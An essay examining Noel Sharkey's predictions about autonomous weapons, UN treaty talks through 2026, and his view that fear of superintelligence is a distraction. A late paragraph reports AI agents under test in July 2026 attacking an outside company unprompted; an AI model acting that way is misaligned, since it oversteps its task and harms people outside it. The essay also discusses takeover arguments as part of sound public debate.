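Ukraine is the best place to see what armies hand over to software. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before impact, so developers have added onboard targeting. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this could raise the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

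That is a large improvement, but the figure only measures whether the drone hits what the pilot chose, not how often the software drifts on to the wrong object or whether the pilot's choice was lawful. By the definition Sharkey gave the Lords, a drone that only locks on to a target isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. It would probably still not meet his 2018 conditions for human control, since nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

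Weapons that search for their own targets seem to be much rarer. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in conflict zones in select instances but haven't been widely rolled out. Campaigners have an incentive to say that these weapons are already widespread, so this is fairly good evidence that they aren't. It also counts against the "soon" in Sharkey's prediction, which he had made 14 years earlier.

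His starting point in 2012 was also questionable. He wrote that all armed robots then in use had a person in the loop, but shortly afterwards described the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself. In 2009 he had cited it as an autonomous weapon already in service. Presumably he didn't count it as a robot. If it is one, armies had taken the person out of the loop before he predicted they would.

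Sharkey named four weapons when the Lords asked for current examples, but they do not settle the matter. One was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that he called "apparently fully autonomous". He told UK Parliament that he believed it had been tested in Syria but had "no real evidence". The better-known claim is about Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters there, and that they were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer has said that an operator has to approve attacks. Sharkey may have confused the two countries or had another report in mind, but his caution was justified in either case.

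Sharkey more or less said that he relied on the manufacturer's advertising for two Russian weapons, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet. Kalashnikov had been openly testing a targeting system based on machine learning for several years, and Sharkey said the company promoted both drones as having such systems on board. Russia has used both in Ukraine. Some Lancet footage shows a box fixing on a vehicle, but it doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the vehicle.

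The Bayraktar is his weakest example. He said it was "supposed to have fully autonomous modes", but on the TB2, the model that Ukraine made famous in 2022, those modes cover flying, take-off and landing, while a crew on the ground decides when to fire.

Richard Moyes told the same session that armies had not generally adopted weapons that automatically target people. He said sentry guns on the Korean border could do this, but nobody was using them that way.

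The most detailed reports of software selecting people describe target lists used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the program was wrong in about 10% of cases and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. At that error rate, about 3,700 people on the list would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check each target independently. If the officers were right, human review made very little difference, which is close to what Sharkey rejected in 2018 as level 3 of his scale.

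### Why weak machines can arrive early

Sharkey's predictions that machines will stay bad at judging people for decades and that armies will soon let them do it are compatible. Armies decide what to deploy according to what they are willing to tolerate, which can be far below what the law requires. For example, they have laid millions of landmines, which can't tell one person from another.

Sharkey described how this could happen with robots. In 2008 he worried that people would argue for going ahead immediately because smarter robots, with an "artificial conscience", were on the way. In 2012 he added competition between states, asking what would restrain a country losing a war to an enemy with autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that arming a robot is easy once it exists, as the Americans had shown in 2001 by putting missiles on the Predator, until then a surveillance drone.

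Sharkey seems to have missed that jamming would become a strong incentive to build autonomous weapons. In 2013 he gave it as a reason not to trust them. It has encouraged their development in Ukraine, because a drone that doesn't need a radio link can keep working when the enemy jams radio signals.

His evidence to the Lords also contains a counterexample to his argument. An American system called REDOWL could locate a sniper by sound and turn to shoot. According to Sharkey, nobody deployed it, because it would fire at ricochets and possibly at a friendly soldier who was shooting back. So armies do sometimes wait for a machine to get better, at least when its mistakes would kill their own side, but civilians can't count on the same caution.

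### What the Lords concluded

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, accepted in principle the government's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible", but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". The committee had heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), which also complained that the members all came from the political and military establishment. If so, their criticism carries more weight, because they were unlikely to sympathise with a campaign against killer robots.

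Sharkey got part of what he wanted. The committee urged ministers to adopt almost the same definition of a fully autonomous weapon as he had proposed. It said that accountability cannot pass to machines and that human control must cover a weapon's whole life, particularly the selection and attack of targets. It also wanted proof that Britain could carry out legal reviews of weapons that keep learning after deployment. Sharkey had told the committee that reviewing an autonomous weapon properly was "almost impossible".

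The committee took its strongest position on nuclear weapons, where it wanted AI prohibited in command, control and communications, as Salerno-Garthwaite (2023) reported in *Lords*. It was more cautious about autonomous weapons in general. Sharkey's one recommendation had been that the government acknowledge the need to prohibit very dangerous systems. The committee asked the government to "lead by example" in international work on regulation, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, and left open whether the outcome should be a binding treaty.

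In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers refused even to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. They argued that campaigners would treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They opposed weapons without meaningful human control, but said that control could come from "context-appropriate human involvement" at many points, including when a system is designed and when its limits are set. They added that a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a crowded city.

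This is looser than in 2009, when Nigel Mills of the defence contractor QinetiQ told the BBC that his company wasn't working on completely autonomous drones because British rules of engagement didn't allow them. The government can now say that people are involved even if nobody approves the particular shot. Sharkey's prediction about the loop seems to have held up better in British policy than on the battlefield.

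### The treaty he expected to be hard

Sharkey had doubts about the UN route from the start. The obvious forum was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already banned blinding lasers. In 2012 he thought it would be hard to add autonomous robots to its list, because a robot isn't a weapon until someone arms it, and by then it might be too late. He saw more promise in copying the coalitions of non-governmental organisations behind the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China had stayed out of both treaties, but he wrote that there had been "little substantial use" of the weapons since.

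A 2009 arms control proposal held that a complete ban would probably fail and might not even be desirable. It favoured banning particular kinds of offensive weapon and making special provisions for defensive ones. By 2023 Moyes, and to some extent Sharkey, held a fairly similar position.

The CCW took up the subject in 2014, only two years after Sharkey had thought it might be too difficult, and a formal group of experts began meeting in 2017. Sharkey presented his guidelines to this group in April 2018. The main obstacle turned out to be the CCW's consensus rule rather than the arming of robots, because any one country can stop an agreement. Paddy Walker, who gave evidence to the Lords alongside Sharkey, said that Russia was deciding the agenda's ambition, scope and pace.

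In June 2023 Moyes told the Lords that he expected a legal instrument within three to five years, or by June 2028 at the latest. Sharkey said "I agree", though he may only have been agreeing that international law should come before national rules. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with British support, and Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

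The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the obvious chance to meet Guterres's deadline. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Foulkes (2026) reported in NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting binding controls.

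Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was weakened over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later that night an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

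States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates binding rules, so his account isn't neutral, and much of the argument took place behind closed doors. He is specific about Russia's objections on the last night but vaguer in his charge that the United States helped to weaken the text, though campaigners also told the Associated Press that both countries had blocked stronger language.

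Sharkey was right that the CCW would be a hard route, but for the wrong reason. His preferred alternative remains untried. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to work outside the CCW, roughly as Sharkey suggested 14 years earlier.

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which he wanted to copy, look less secure than they did in 2012. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania left the treaty banning them in March 2025, and the same year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A coalition treaty on autonomous weapons could still restrain the countries that sign it, and might make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. But it would probably begin without Russia or the United States, and its members would face the same pressure to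 leave if a neighbour that hadn't signed threatened them.

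## His view that fear of superintelligence is a distraction

While campaigning for a treaty, Sharkey has repeatedly had to explain that he isn't warning about a machine takeover. He thinks the fear of a takeover is misplaced, and by 2023 he was saying that it also distracts people from the harm AI already does.

The fear is of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes the basic argument, which the British mathematician Irving John Good made in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this prospect the singularity. An article from the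 University of Sydney describes the singularity as the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist by 2023.

### What he has said

Sharkey's fullest statement on the subject is his *New Scientist* interview of August 2009, "Why AI is a dangerous dream". He picked out the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that computers would overtake the brain in processing speed and become our superiors, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with machines and live forever by 2045. Sharkey called these "just fairy tales", according to bit-tech's *The story of artificial intelligence* (2012). He said they assumed that intelligence is computational, and added, "It might be, and equally it might not be."

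He also said that machines have no will or desire, so he couldn't see why they would "want" to take over, and that the intelligent one is the person who designs the program (World of Weird Things, *artificial intelligence gets a reality check*, 2009). He complained that newspaper reporters used to ring him up, then thank him and hang up when they heard he didn't believe in a robot takeover.

Sharkey described AI as a science of illusion. In the extract in Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence*, he compared robotics to the work of the old automata makers, going back to Hero of Alexandria, who used tricks to make people believe that their machines were alive. Modern robots recognise emotions and move silicone faces to show empathy, and people complete the illusion because they readily see animals in machines. He thought the field would progress faster if researchers admitted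 to being tricksters, and he later made much the same complaint about Arkin's "guilt" variable. He feared that people who believed the illusion would hand over war, policing and the care of the vulnerable to machines that feel nothing. For example, care robots might keep old people out of institutions, but families might then leave them entirely to the robots, even though a visiting carer is often their only human contact.

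That same month he told Times Higher Education that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, and that it was "here today rather than in some distant future".

His opinion of a takeover hardly changed after that, though his list of present dangers grew. According to the notes for BBC Radio 4's *The Life Scientific* (2013), he still thought AI "a dangerous dream". BuzzFeed News' *Rise Of Robots Means UK Is "Sleepwalking" Into Danger* (2015) reports that at the launch of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics in December 2015, he talked about lost jobs, cameras on care robots, and terrorists who might load 50 self-driving cars with explosives. UCD's *Are robots out to get us?* (2019) describes a talk in Dublin where he spent much of the time on biased algorithms and police face recognition. By his figures, at least 95% of the people the technology picked out of crowds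 were innocent.

On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sharkey responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there is "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed most of the risk on "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype", and said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems".

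Sharkey has no known later statements about superintelligence, and no known detailed ones about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. There is no sign that he has changed his view, but his opinion of the AI of 2026 is unknown.

### Three claims that come apart

Sharkey argues that machines are not intelligent and may never be, that weak machines with lethal power are dangerous now, and that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from that danger. He tends to make these three claims together, but each needs separate evidence.

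The danger from weak machines doesn't depend on whether machines could ever think. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years can still agree that a radar-seeking munition might dive on a hospital. Sharkey's argument about this danger requires only the much narrower claim that the software in today's weapons can't judge whom it is allowed to attack.

He probably doesn't separate the claims because he thinks they have a common cause. He told Times Higher Education that the military "have a strange view of AI based on science fiction". If he is right, officers who trust a robot to choose targets and futurists who expect robots to take over are both overestimating what robots can do. This may well be true of some officers. But armies also have practical reasons for building these weapons, such as the need to keep them working when radio links are jammed, and correcting their view of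 AI wouldn't remove those reasons.

Some of his objections to robot weapons don't depend on the machines being stupid, so they would hold even if he were completely wrong about machine intelligence. A permanent ban needs objections of this kind. In a BBC article by Jane Wakefield, excerpted in Afflictor's *In The Long Run, There Is A Lot To Worry About*, he called it "the ultimate human indignity to have a machine kill you". He also said that nobody can predict a war between robots, because neither side knows how the other has programmed its own. Cleverer robots would presumably be harder to predict.

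### Whether the mind is a computation

In the interview, Sharkey said that there was "no evidence of an artificial toehold in sentience", and that some believers in the computational theory of mind argue almost religiously. When he calls the theory an assumption, they ask whether he thinks the mind is supernatural. He answers that the mind could be a physical system that a computer cannot recreate.

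*Noel Sharkey on AI* (2009), a Thinking as Profession blog post, called this the silliest answer in the interview. It said that the computational theory is built on evidence and that asking a critic for an alternative isn't religious. It also argued that the kind of thing being simulated matters. A simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet, but a simulated abacus really does calculate, and a simulated chess player can beat you.

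Members of an online forum that took machine intelligence very seriously were ruder. They mainly complained that Sharkey never says what the brain does that a computer couldn't do. One suggested that brains might depend on continuous physical processes that step-by-step computing can't copy, but added that Sharkey should have said so if that was what he meant. Another compared the interview to arguments from 1903 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

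The comparison with flight is unfair, because Sharkey said that nobody knows whether machine minds are possible, not that they are impossible. An anonymous commenter on the Thinking as a Profession post defended him on these grounds, pointing out that a person can question a theory without having a better one, and that simulating something is different from recreating it. The theory also has a gap, because philosophers disagree about when a physical object counts as carrying out a particular computation, and on some accounts a clock carries out all of them. Without an agreed test, one can't be sure that a program and a brain are carrying out the same computation.

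This is a decent defence of agnosticism about sentience, but it gives much less support to his dismissal of a takeover, because the people who fear one are worried about what machines can do. A chess program can beat people without wanting to win, and a machine without desires could likewise be very good at pursuing a goal that people had specified badly. When Sharkey said there was no evidence that machines would ever "overtake us or gain sentience", he treated two different questions as one.

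Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths in London and a member of ICRAC, goes further than Sharkey. Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* argues that computers will never match every aspect of the human mind. He says they cannot be conscious, because the steps of any run of a program can be mapped on to the changing states of a rock. If running the program were enough for consciousness, the rock would be conscious too. He also says computers do not understand anything, and borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols, without knowing a word of the language.

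Bishop's remaining argument, about mathematical insight, comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unproved. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, and so must be doing something that no program does. Critics have disputed this step for decades. They often object that a person can see the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people don't know that about a complicated system.

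### The AI of 2026

Sharkey's account of how AI works is badly out of date. In 2009 he said that language programs "search databases to find conversationally appropriate sentences", which was a fair description of many chatbots at the time. Today's language models compose their answers piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they can't have looked up the solutions because nobody had found them before.

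This makes it hard to maintain that all the intelligence belongs to the programmer, who couldn't have written the proofs. It also doesn't fit Sharkey's remark about chess, that machines do some of the smart things people do "in dumb ways". Wieland (2015), who welcomed the interview for his own reasons, quotes the remark approvingly in a creationist article, *Robots will not take over the world*, and explains it as brute force calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof takes 40 steps and there are 50 plausible moves at each. The number of possible sequences is about 1 followed by 68 zeros. No computer could try them all, so a system that finds the proof must have some way of telling which moves are promising. One can refuse to call this intelligence, but that has very little bearing on what machines can do.

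The results are also awkward for Bishop, who concluded that computers lack creative mathematical insight and that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the AI alone. It's now hard to see what that insight would add in practice, at least in mathematics. The results don't refute Penrose, though, since a machine can prove many hard theorems without stepping outside a formal system.

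Success in mathematics doesn't affect Sharkey's arguments about consciousness and understanding, or his agnosticism about sentience. A proof is not evidence that the system that found it feels anything. Success in mathematics also doesn't settle whether a machine can judge whom it may lawfully attack. A mathematician or another program can check each line of a proof, and the problem stays the same while the machine works on it. Nobody can check in this way whether a man in a doorway is about to surrender, and an enemy will try to mislead the machine.

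Sharkey's other reason for dismissing a takeover was that machines don't want anything, and Bishop asks why a robot would set out to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to. In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked an outside company without being told to. The attack required neither human misuse nor a lust for power in the agents. It was a long way from subjugating mankind, and since people had set the task and failed to contain the agents, one could describe it as another case of giving a machine too much power. But Sharkey tends to locate the danger in human decisions, which leaves out cases where a machine does something that no person decided on.

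### Whether the fear distracts

In 2009 Sharkey argued that superintelligence distracted people from killing machines. In his 2023 statement he instead named inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice, job interviews and airports. He didn't mention weapons, although he gave evidence about them to the House of Lords the following month. An article in Noema about the same extinction warning is closer to his earlier view, and lists military misuse of AI among the more pressing risks that fear of superintelligence could draw attention away from. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, whose response the Science Media Centre published with his, suspected the big technology companies of using the subject to divert attention from their own decisions.

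In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this view in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and some British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

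People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently become less worried about immediate harms, which all groups considered more likely than catastrophe. The one result in Sharkey's favour came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

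This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed supply of worry, so that fearing extinction makes them worry less about bias or unemployment. It is weaker evidence against Sharkey, because the immediate harms in the study included bias, misinformation and job losses but not autonomous weapons. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, whereas his complaint was partly about the journalists who choose the headlines. Fear of superintelligence could also distract ministers and funders without distracting the public.

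Extinction may be too remote a subject to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They add that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. These findings support Sharkey's advice to talk about present dangers, but make it less plausible that talk of extinction has been drawing attention away from them.

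The case of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also counts against Sharkey's view. In May 2014 Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in a newspaper warning about advanced AI, which Robohub's *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015) cites as an example of collective fear. A year later ICRAC interviewed him for its podcast. That summer Russell, Hawking and Tegmark signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Russell later appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny assassin drones that campaigners showed at the UN talks in Geneva. The example of a few well-known people doesn't show where everyone's attention went. But they brought the campaign publicity it would have struggled to get alone, and some of them came to it because they were already worried about AI in general.

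The UN General Assembly passed its resolution on autonomous weapons less than seven months after the extinction statement, and Britain backed it about seven weeks after holding a summit on the risks of advanced AI. Since then, the main obstacles to a treaty have been Russian and American opposition and the need for consensus, and there is little reason to think that fewer articles about superintelligence would have changed either.

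Bishop shares Sharkey's contempt for the singularity but still takes existential risk seriously. He fears "artificial stupidity", particularly when automatic systems react to each other. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies to more than $23 million. Bishop imagines armed robots on the Korean border interacting in a similar way, with a small incursion escalating into a nuclear confrontation. In a shorter essay, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he says that AI may threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than us. Sharkey's own remark about robots fighting robots suggests a similar danger, so his flat statement in 2023 that there is no existential threat is rather surprising.

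His objection to looking for "risks that don't yet exist" is also hard to reconcile with his own record. In 2007 he was warning about weapons that armies had mostly not built. BuzzFeed News reported that at the 2015 launch he urged people to think hard about robotics "before it sneaks up and bites us", because policymakers had waited too long to deal with the internet. He could reply that his warnings about weapons were based on military plans and budgets, whereas the singularity was only speculation. That distinction was fair in 2009, but it is less fair now that several AI companies have publicly made superintelligence their goal and are spending heavily to reach it.
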